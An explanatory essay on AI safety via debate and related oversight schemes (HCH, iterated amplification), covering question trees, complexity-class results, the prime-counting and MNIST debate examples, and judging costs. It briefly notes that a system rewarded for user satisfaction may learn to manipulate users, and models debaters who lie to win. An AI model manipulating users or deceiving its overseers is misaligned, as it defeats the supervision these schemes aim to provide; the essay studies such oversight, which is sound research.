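# Choosing one contested branch in AI debate instead of expanding the whole question tree

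## The question tree and the cost of answering all of it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with limited time, and training rewards the side the judge prefers. The method is appealing largely because it saves the judge work. A hard question depends on smaller questions, which depend on still smaller ones, and there are soon too many for people to answer. The debaters pick one disputed subquestion at each level, so the judge follows a single line of argument down to a point small enough to check. Researchers have argued since 2018 over how much work this saves the judge and when it leads to the right answer.

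Developers need a shortcut because training such systems requires some way to score an answer. The rules of Go supply a score, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a dog. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers harder tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them or take in enough to judge another's attempt. Developers could wait several years to see how a policy turns out, but a system learns very slowly from such feedback. Rewarding the system for users' reported satisfaction is easier, but it may then learn to manipulate the users.

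### Taking one question apart

Christiano and colleagues' main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. They split it into three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what risks each one carries. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance over the years, non-monetary harms (disruption, damage to the landscape), and how to weigh spending now against spending later. Construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. At about this level, a person with a search engine can look up the answers.

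Each person then reports an answer to the person above. Suppose, with invented figures, that tram lines like design A have cost 900 million elsewhere and that a tunnel adds 100 million. Whoever handles construction reports 1,000 million, and whoever handles maintenance reports 300 million. Whoever handles the cost question therefore reports 1,300 million for A, against 1,100 million for design B. The person at the top learns that A costs 200 million more and serves more passengers, and decides that the extra service is worth it. Now suppose that the 900 million figure should have been 1,500 million. The gap is really 800 million, and the decision might well go the other way, but the person at the top never saw the faulty figure. One false answer at the bottom can change the answer at the top, though many false answers would not.

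Combining answers takes value judgements as well as addition, which is the easier part. To combine cost with usefulness, for example, somebody has to decide how much a shorter wait for a bus is worth. Similar judgements are needed at every level up the tree.

The whole structure is a question tree. The original question is the root, every question is a node, and the questions that a person can judge directly are the leaves. In real trees, the number of subquestions varies from question to question, so theorists usually work with a regular tree. Its width q is the number of subquestions under each question, and its depth d is the number of levels below the root. A full tree has q<sup>d</sup> leaves.

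### HCH, an ideal way of answering every node

In January 2016, Paul Christiano described an idealised procedure for answering such a tree in a short essay, *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he later reposted on the forum LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2018). He imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

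In an interview with Filan (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained the scheme using the example of choosing a holiday destination. One copy of the traveller looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, a third checks travel restrictions, and the original combines the findings. Each copy has the same abilities and limited time. The hope is that the final answer reflects what the person would conclude after thinking for far longer. It should also reflect the person's good intentions, since that same person is trying to help at every part of the tree.

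Readers of the essay asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy of him, and nobody does any work. The recursion stops if he answers what he can and passes on only questions smaller than the one he received. Without a rule like this, the definition doesn't determine a single answer, because a chain of questions that loops back on itself can have several self-consistent sets of answers. Some of these sets are bad, and paulfchristiano conceded that someone would have to rule them out.

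People can only guess how hard a problem the scheme could solve. One reader proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten queries to the level below, and asked what the hardest problem they could solve would be. paulfchristiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could pass each other references to longer texts, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces that people can handle separately, which must be true to some degree for anything built on question trees to work.

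### Counting the nodes

*Factored Cognition*, a project by Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of decomposition, illustrates the growth. In its example, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can use up to 100 assistants, who are fast copies of that person and also have 15 minutes each. If each assistant has 100 assistants of their own, the group numbers 10,101 and has about 2,500 hours of work time in total. One more layer brings the group to just over a million.

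A tree of width 10 and depth 6 has fewer branches at each step but ends up about as large. The table allows 15 minutes per node.

| Level | Questions at this level | Questions so far | Hours of work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 111 | 28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 2,778 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 111,111 | 27,778 |
| 6 (leaves) | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | 277,778 |

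The tree has 1,111,111 nodes, of which 1,000,000 are leaves. The general formula for the number of nodes is (q<sup>d+1</sup> − 1)/(q − 1). One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 139 years to answer all of it. Skipping the upper levels would save little, because nine tenths of the nodes are leaves. Adding a seventh level would multiply the number of leaves by 10, and doubling the width to 20 instead would multiply it by 64.

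HCH is an ideal that nobody can run in full, because people can't be copied and it would take far too many copies anyway. Even small imitations with volunteers are awkward. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 nodes takes 30 different people, because each is supposed to work without knowing what the others have seen.

### Amplification, or training on the level below

Amplification is meant to provide the benefit of HCH without literally expanding the tree. A developer trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants. The person breaks a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, the person combines the answers, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the system that answers the subquestions X<sub>k</sub> and the stronger system trained on the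 person's combined answers X<sub>k+1</sub>. X<sub>k+1</sub> can then answer the subquestions of harder questions.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example from computer security. People can do the smallest tasks themselves, such as saying whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and a model learns those tasks from their demonstrations. For a larger task, such as defending a collection of servers and routers, a person asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Models from the earlier stage answer these questions. Each round of training expands only one level of the tree and relies on the model's existing skill for everything below it. If each question splits into ten, the person reads ten subanswers, however deep the full tree is.

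Christiano and colleagues ran the process continuously instead of in separate stages. They also trained a second model to imitate the person's part, choosing the subquestions and combining the subanswers, so most of the training data needed no human. At the start, the main model answers at random, so its subanswers are effectively no help. It learns to answer the easiest questions first. Those answers then make slightly harder questions answerable, so the model keeps learning from answers slightly better than its own. They write that, if all goes well, the result approximates the behaviour of "an exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

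Their experiments were small and used a short hand-written program in place of a human to decompose questions. One of the five tasks shows the mechanism. A hidden table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and the question asks for the sum over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either digit. The question splits into two, one with 0 in place of the first star and one with 1, and its answer is the sum of their answers. Repeating this for all four stars produces a tree of width 2 and depth 4, with 16 leaves, each a single look-up. The training process called the program about 10,000 times for this task and between 6,000 and 24,000 times for the other four. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training, but used about twice the computation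 per question.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from decompositions without ever seeing a correct final answer. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether people can decompose the problems that matter. Saving this work also means that mistakes can pass upwards, because a person who combines ten subanswers relies on a model that learned from earlier answers, which relied on an earlier version of the model. In the experiments, accuracy was slightly lower on questions one level deeper, because a correct answer there required several correct answers from the level below. If each of ten subanswers has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%.

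### P, NP and PSPACE

Theorists compare these schemes by asking which classes of problem each could solve in principle. Three classes from computer science recur throughout the discussion.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is deciding whether a number is prime. The restriction matters because faster growth soon requires too many steps to be practical. For an input of length 50, the cube of the length is 125,000, while 2 to the power of the length is over a quadrillion.

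NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. One example is deciding whether a school can fit its exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. A finished timetable is quick to check, but there is no known fast method that always finds one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies the distinction between P and NP to tasks whose individual steps are human judgements. Suppose a researcher writes a plan for reviewing the evidence on caffeine and learning in college students: collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and run a stated statistical model. Carrying out this plan is a P-type task. If the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, someone must first devise a plan and a justification that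 others can check, which makes it an NP-type task. Either way, a person must decide what counts as a clear flaw in each case, and these judgements make supervision expensive.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a very large number. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> candidates, far too many to test one after another, but a computer needs to store only the current candidate and a running count. Answering a question tree also takes little memory. Someone working through the 10-by-6 tree one branch at a time can discard the notes on a branch once it has an answer, so they never need to keep more than about 60 subanswers, even though the tree has more than a million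 questions.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the classes are only an analogy for human judges. The classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, but a person has limited time. A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post that sorts supervision schemes by class, pointed out that he could solve small instances of a notoriously hard NP problem by hand but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

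### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

PSPACE can also be defined by contests between two players that last a polynomial number of moves. Irving and colleagues match amplification to the recursive definition and debate to this one. A debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one side wins, the other loses.

A small game can introduce the terms. Two envelopes on the left table contain £3 and £5, and two on the right contain £1 and £9. Both players know what each envelope contains. Alice chooses a table, then Bob opens one envelope on it and pays her that amount from his own money. Bob will always open the envelope with less money, so Alice expects £3 from the left table and £1 from the right, and she goes left. This is optimal play, meaning that neither player could do better against the best possible opponent. Their plans also form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player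 gains by deviating alone. If Alice switches tables, she gets £1, and if Bob opens the other envelope on the left, he pays £5. Bob's plan to open the £1 envelope on the right matters too, even though he never carries it out, because otherwise Alice would go right for the £9.

A spectator who knows the rules but not the amounts sees inside only one of the four envelopes. If both players play optimally, that envelope contains £3, which is the value of the whole game. If Bob blunders and opens the £5 envelope, the spectator gets the wrong value and can't tell. The judge of a question tree with a million leaves is in the same position. Under what conditions, if any, can the judge learn the value of the root without visiting most of the tree?

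## 2018: Two opponents examine one path through the tree

Irving and colleagues leave the choice of path to the two debaters. Each debater wants the judge to see the weakest point in the other's answer, so if both play well, the path they take should lead to a point that settles the question. The basic game has five rules:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
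3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater simply tries to win as often as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns the debaters their sides, so neither has to defend an answer it believes to be false. Developers would train a model by having it play many games against a copy of itself, much as programs learn to play Go. They could also train a second model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so people would need to judge only some of the games. After training, the debates can stop, and users take the answer the model gives at the second step.

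All of this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater's best way to win is to give a correct answer and defend it.

### One line of argument

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns, doubting that another statement could change the judge's mind.

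The debate doesn't end just because the judge feels confident, since that confidence can be misplaced. After Bob's opening answer, the judge may have felt sure of Bali because they had forgotten about the passport. One statement later, they may have felt just as sure of Alaska because they didn't know about the expedited service.

The debaters leave out most of the relevant facts, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. A complete answer would weigh facts like these for every possible destination. Irving and colleagues argue that debates can be short because they follow only one path through the tree of possible arguments. They think most long arguments are long because they go down many branches.

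Suppose Alice had changed her answer to Hawaii instead of mentioning the passport. She should lose, even if Hawaii is the best place to go. Her opening answer in effect claimed that no destination beats Alaska. Bob needed only one counterexample, and by switching to Hawaii she concedes that he has found one. If she could switch without penalty, Bob would have to argue against Hawaii, then against her next suggestion, and the judge would have to follow each argument. Losing also gives her a reason to open with Hawaii in the next game. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because any other opening answer loses to a better reply.

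Refuting one point must also be enough to win. Suppose each of Alice's claims rests on three supporting points, each of these rests on three more, and so on for six levels. If Bob can win by refuting one point, the debate follows one disputed point per level, six in all, whereas answering everything Alice said would mean addressing 729 points on the sixth level alone. The rule makes sense because Alice claims that all her supporting points hold, so one false point makes her claim false.

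Judges in competitive debating, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues expected some people to find their rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still want to believe the powerful one. The researchers thought judges might need explicit instructions on this.

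### One quantifier per turn

To work out what such debates could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. H reads the question and the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later researchers dropped. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements.

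The game with the envelopes shows the main idea. Take the claim that on at least one of the two tables, every envelope contains £3 or more. Logicians write ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all", and they call these symbols quantifiers. In this notation, the claim is:

∃ table ∀ envelope on it: the envelope contains at least £3.

Alice defends the claim by choosing a table, because she needs only one where every envelope holds at least £3. Bob then attacks the claim by choosing an envelope on that table, since a single one with less than £3 would refute her choice. The judge opens that envelope. The left table has £3 and £5, so the claim is true and Alice wins by choosing that table. If the claim had said £4 instead of £3, it would be false, because each table has an envelope with less than £4, and Bob would win whichever table Alice chose.

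A debate with n statements has the same form with more turns. For a yes-or-no question q, with Alice arguing for yes, it corresponds to the formula

∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n−1</sub>) = 1.

Alice makes the statements x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and Bob makes the ones in between. The proof starts from the textbook result that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when this formula is true. The remaining step is to show that Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

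We can determine who can force a win by working backwards from the finished debates, each of which H assigns to Alice or Bob. When Alice makes the next statement, she can force a win if at least one possible statement leads to a position she can win, which is the condition ∃ expresses. When Bob makes the next statement, Alice can force a win only if every statement open to him leads to a position she can win, which is the condition ∀ expresses. Applying these two rules turn by turn back to the beginning shows that Alice can force a win from the start if the formula is true, and that Bob can if it is false. Under optimal play, H therefore names Alice as the winner exactly when the answer to q is yes.

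With six turns and ten possible statements at each turn, the tree has a million leaves, each a possible debate. All of them matter to the truth of the formula, but H reads only one. The debaters take the others into account when they choose their statements.

The number of turns determines how hard a question the debate can settle. With no statements, H must answer the question alone, which limits debate to problems in P. With one statement from Alice, H can check a proposed solution, which gives NP. Adding a reply from Bob gives Σ<sub>2</sub>P, and each further turn moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

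### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues show how a debate would handle their prime-counting problem. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Alice is the proposer, who states an answer and the subanswers that support it. Bob is the challenger, who picks one subanswer to dispute. Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

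| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | | |

After four choices, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5 and gives the win to Bob. The judge has done four small additions and tested one number.

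However Alice had split her seven primes, at least one half would have been wrong, because her total is one too high and the errors in the two halves must add up to the error in the total. If she claims 5 and 2, the lower half is wrong, and if she claims 3 and 4, both are. Bob can always pick a half with an error, and the same argument applies when Alice splits that half, so she eventually has to make a false claim about a single number.

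If Alice had truthfully claimed six, with four in the lower half and two in the upper, she could have given the true count at every step. Whichever halves Bob chose, he would reach a true claim about a single number and lose. But if Alice claims seven and Bob mistakenly picks the lower half, where her count of four is correct, she can tell the truth from then on, so Bob loses and the judge accepts the wrong total.

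Each choice halves the range, so a debate about the 2<sup>n</sup> numbers below 2<sup>n</sup> takes n choices. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 choices, and Alice's counts take up about 10,000 binary digits in total. This way of moving down a question tree is called path selection. The prime-counting tree has width 2 and depth n, and the judge visits one of its 2<sup>n</sup> leaves.

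Some questions need a longer path than the limit on statements allows, and Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be able to say so honestly. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game with best play, and the debate may last only 100 moves. Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob proves her wrong if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, her answer is justified. Judges should require such a test before accepting a plea of ignorance, because without one debaters could plead ignorance on any question.

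### From primes to any program

The same halving works for any program that fits in limited memory. Suppose a snapshot of a running program, meaning everything it needs to continue, takes 100 bits, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible snapshots. A program that returns to an earlier snapshot loops forever, so any run that finishes takes fewer than 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Alice claims that the program ends by answering yes, and she gives the snapshot halfway through the run. Bob disputes either that the starting snapshot leads to hers or that hers leads to the end she claims. She then gives the snapshot halfway through the part he disputes.

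After about 100 choices, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the program's rules. By then the judge has read about 100 snapshots of 100 bits each. If the program answers no, Alice can't avoid making a false claim, because no middle snapshot can make both halves of her claim true.

This also shows where the textbook result in the proof comes from. Alice claims that there exists a suitable halfway snapshot, and her claim must hold for all the halves Bob might pick, so ∃ and ∀ alternate. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) used the same halving to prove that an alternating Turing machine can solve any problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. An alternating Turing machine is an imaginary computer that, at some branching points, accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and at others only if every branch does. *Favorite Theorems* (2006),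 a blog post about this work, describes the machine as a game in which one player chooses at the first kind of point and an opponent chooses at the second.

Chandra and colleagues also proved the converse, that anything the alternating machine can decide in polynomial time is in PSPACE, because an ordinary computer can work through such a game one line of play at a time, just as it can a question tree. Debate with a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

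Computer scientists had also studied judges who hear from two rival experts. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with the model, known as refereed games. An efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, who argue for opposite answers. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that with a single round of messages, the verifier can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can solve everything in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. The extra power depends on privacy, because a verifier whose random choices are public can solve only problems in PSPACE, even with polynomially many rounds, according to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games. The debaters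 of 2018 also see everything, so their game has the same limit.

The idea had a practical use in cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to several powerful servers. The client can find the correct result if at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the size of the job, so a run of a billion steps would take about 30 halvings. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tests it on live cloud servers. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) applies a similar search to disputes about blockchain records. The verifier compares two provers' trees of data and moves down to the first leaf on which they differ.

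Debate has two difficulties that these systems don't. Every step of a cloud computation follows exact rules, so a machine can settle the last disagreement, whereas in debate a person has to settle it. Canetti and colleagues also assume that one server is honest. Developers training two copies of the same model can't assume that either copy is honest, so they have to make honesty the winning strategy.

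### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues eventually wanted to use debate in ordinary language, but the language models of 2018 were too weak. So they tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with pixels in place of statements. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed.

The honest debater argued for the correct digit, and the liar argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, for a total of six in one version and four in the other. They could reveal only nonzero pixels, which are parts of the pen stroke, and could not misreport them. The judge then scored both digits on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

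Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then left it unchanged during the debates. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each debater's pixels by trying 10,000 continuations per move and checking the judge's response to each. This approximates optimal play, but it gives both debaters unrestricted access to the judge, which they wouldn't have with a human judge.

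They ran two versions of the game. In one, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge scored any wrong digit highest. The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with the honest debater's win rate in each version.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
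| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The debate figures are averages over who moves first. The second player has an advantage, and when the honest debater moved first with four pixels against an uncommitted liar, it won only 51.0% of games, hardly better than random pixels. To test a committed liar, Irving and colleagues tried each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. Because the search is noisy, taking the best of nine results overstates the liar's strength, so they averaged three games for each lie to reduce this bias. Without the averaging, the honest debater still won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

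Making the liar name a digit in advance accounts for about half of the improvement over random pixels in the six-pixel version and more than two thirds in the four-pixel version. Once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater only needs pixels that rule out that digit. If the image is a 4 and the liar says 9, the honest debater can use every turn to show pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which pixels appear and then choose whichever wrong digit fits them best, so the honest debater has to guard against all nine wrong digits with the same two or three pixels.

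Prime counting works for the same reason. Following one path is enough only if Alice has to state the counts for both halves before Bob picks one, and can't revise them afterwards. Suppose she claims there are seven primes below 16, but doesn't have to give a count for either half until Bob has picked. She can then truthfully say two if he picks the upper half, or four if he picks the lower half. Her total is false, but Bob can't find the error because she can always assign the extra prime to the half he didn't pick.

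Irving and colleagues apply the same principle to a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake in the proof is in Lemma 23.8. Bob replies that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check. Alice accepted everything before the lemma when she said it contained the first mistake, so she can't keep rejecting earlier lines that Bob relies on.

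The MNIST result is good evidence that commitment helps, but weaker evidence for debate on harder questions, because the debaters knew more than the judge but didn't reason better, and there were no subquestions to break down. Lies also succeeded on about one image in nine even in the best case. Most of these lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of allowing only nonzero pixels, because an honest debater couldn't reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

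Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, and each can reveal a single pixel to a third person, who can't see the photograph. Alice might say that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the argument narrows to one pixel whose colour they disagree about. Alice doesn't need to reveal every pixel she describes, because Bob can reveal any pixel she misreports and win. If he doesn't, he accepts her description. The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues left a proper experiment to others.

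### Random events and mixed evidence

Halving a computation works because each step has exactly one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that a simulation with random steps doesn't have this property. Suppose the question is how 100 coin tosses might typically turn out, and Alice says they all come up heads. Bob objects, and she reports 50 heads in each half, then 25 in each quarter. When they get down to one toss, she claims it came up heads, which is plausible. The chance of 100 heads in a row is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, but Bob can't catch her at any single toss. A liar who chooses the random outcomes at every step can steer a simulated economy or epidemic in the same way.

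Irving and colleagues considered several repairs but left the problem open. The question could specify the random numbers in advance, so that each step has one correct result again. This preserves the PSPACE theorem, but the debaters would have to predict exactly how those numbers play out, which is probably impossible to learn for a chaotic system such as the weather. Bob could instead point to a summary figure that reveals the lie, such as the overall share of heads. That works for coins, but the researchers doubted that a suitable figure always exists. He could also present a different, equally plausible outcome that would lead to a different decision, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast.

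The other limit concerns evidence that debaters can't simply add up. Totals are easy to debate, and averages are only a little harder. In both cases, an error in the whole must show up as an error in one of the parts. To dispute the average of a million records, the debaters would halve the data about 20 times, and the judge would need to understand how they describe each subset.

Other kinds of evidence combine in more complicated ways. Suppose a detective gives even odds that a suspect was at the scene, and either of two witnesses alone would raise the odds to 3 to 1. If the witnesses are independent, the odds after hearing both are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second witness is only repeating what the first one told her, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Alice can therefore describe each witness accurately and still get the combined odds wrong.

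Irving and colleagues suggest a protocol in which Alice summarises all the evidence and Bob may challenge any part of the summary, including her claim that the witnesses are independent. Challenging that claim helps only if the judge understands why independence matters. A debater whose argument uses an unfamiliar method of reasoning must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that Bob can attack a weak piece only if Alice overstated it. They wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

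## 2018 to 2020: What debate saves compared with HCH, and who pays

When a question splits cleanly into parts, as prime counting does, it is easy to work out how much less human time debate takes than HCH. For the tree of width 10 and depth 6, we again allow 15 minutes per node. In each round, Alice gives ten subanswers, the judge checks that they would support the answer above them, and Bob disputes one. After six rounds, the judge has read 60 subanswers, and Bob's last pick is a leaf, which the judge checks directly. The judge therefore handles seven nodes (six combining steps and one leaf), which takes an hour and 45 minutes. In HCH, people answer all 1,111,111 nodes, which takes 277,778 hours.

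### The judge's work

In general, the judge reads q subanswers at each of d levels, so the work grows with q times d. The tree has q<sup>d</sup> leaves, so the saving grows exponentially with depth. A seventh level would add ten subanswers to the judge's reading and ten million nodes to the tree. Width has a weaker effect. With ten subquestions and only one level, the judge would read the same ten subanswers as the person at the top of HCH and would save only nine leaf checks.

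Trees with about the same number of leaves can therefore cost the judge very different amounts.

| Width | Depth | Leaves | Nodes in the full tree | Subanswers the judge reads | Nodes the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | 40 | 21 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | 60 | 7 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,101 | 300 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,001 | 2,000 | 3 |

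Narrow trees need less reading but more rounds, and in every round the judge has to see how the subanswers combine. Debaters can split a sum into as many parts as they like, but they have less choice with a question such as which transit system to build, because only some ways of dividing it make sense to a person.

Counting subanswers also ignores their length. Some questions and answers are too big for a judge to read. A question might ask whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe, and an answer might be a 100-page summary of how well a central bank's policy worked. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal only the small parts that bear on their dispute. This works only if the debaters can't misreport what they reveal, because a debate can't settle a question such as whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

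The judge doesn't have to keep the whole debate in mind, either. In principle, someone who can follow only three statements at a time could judge a debate of 100 statements, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. Irving and colleagues suspected that people judging this way would make more mistakes. They also noted that if speaking first or second gives one side an advantage, the debaters can hold a second debate with the order swapped, but this doubles the judge's reading.

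At each level, Bob disputes one subanswer and leaves the other nine alone, so 54 of the 60 subanswers the judge reads go unchecked. Those 54 cover 999,999 of the million leaves. The judge accepts them because Bob, who wants to win, chose to dispute other subanswers.

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski finds it odd that the judge must treat claims about enormous computations as true until an opponent refutes them, which amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. He prefers a judge who weighs each claim on its merits. That judge can settle only problems in NP, because the judge must be able to verify the opening answer. Later turns expose misleading arguments but don't extend the range of problems the judge can settle. Demski suggests that such a judge could reach harder problems by calling further debates on questions that arise during the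 first.

### What the debaters have to know

Alice states only 60 subanswers in a debate, but she can't tell in advance which 60. Bob picks a branch after she has committed herself, so in effect she must be able to answer any of the 1,111,111 questions in the tree correctly.

Bob's task is about as hard. If Alice's answer is false, he has to find a false subanswer among the ten at every level, and one wrong pick can lose him the debate. Each top-level subanswer summarises a branch of 111,111 nodes. People no longer have to answer every question in the tree, but the debaters still need to know the answers.

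The 2018 proof ignores this work by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real model would have to learn to predict the answers without working through everything beneath them in the tree. Go programs already do something similar. The tree of possible games shapes their training, but the network that chooses the moves isn't built like that tree and instead learns from many games which positions tend to win. Similarly, a debater might learn to recognise that a maintenance estimate is too low without pricing every part.

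Irving and colleagues didn't expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argued that the model's capacity and developers' ability to train it would set the limit, because the judge's feedback would in theory be good enough for much harder problems.

Prediction has to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose Alice's main answer is correct, and she has a 99% chance of getting each subanswer right, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are right is only about 55%, and Bob can win by noticing a single mistake. A capable Bob would also steer towards topics where Alice is unreliable.

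Debating may also take more capacity than knowing the answer. If so, a model trained by debate would be weaker than a model of the same size trained another way, and developers would have less reason to use it. Irving and colleagues gave several reasons to hope the difference would be small. Other training methods also use extra networks that developers discard afterwards. Looking for objections is a good way to think, so a strong model might do it without debate training. And if a model can't explain its answers, it may be better to wait for one that can. These reasons are plausible, but they had no measurements of the difference.

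### The cost of training

Judging one debate takes an hour and 45 minutes, and training takes many debates. If it took a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, people would spend 1.75 million hours judging them. That is more than six times the work of answering a single question by HCH. The developers would get a model that can answer many questions, but few could afford the judging.

The plan therefore includes the model that predicts the judge's verdicts. If people judged one debate in a hundred, the total would fall to 17,500 hours, or about a year's work for nine people. Irving and colleagues expected this model to need less training data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could measure its accuracy by showing the same debates to the model and to a person.

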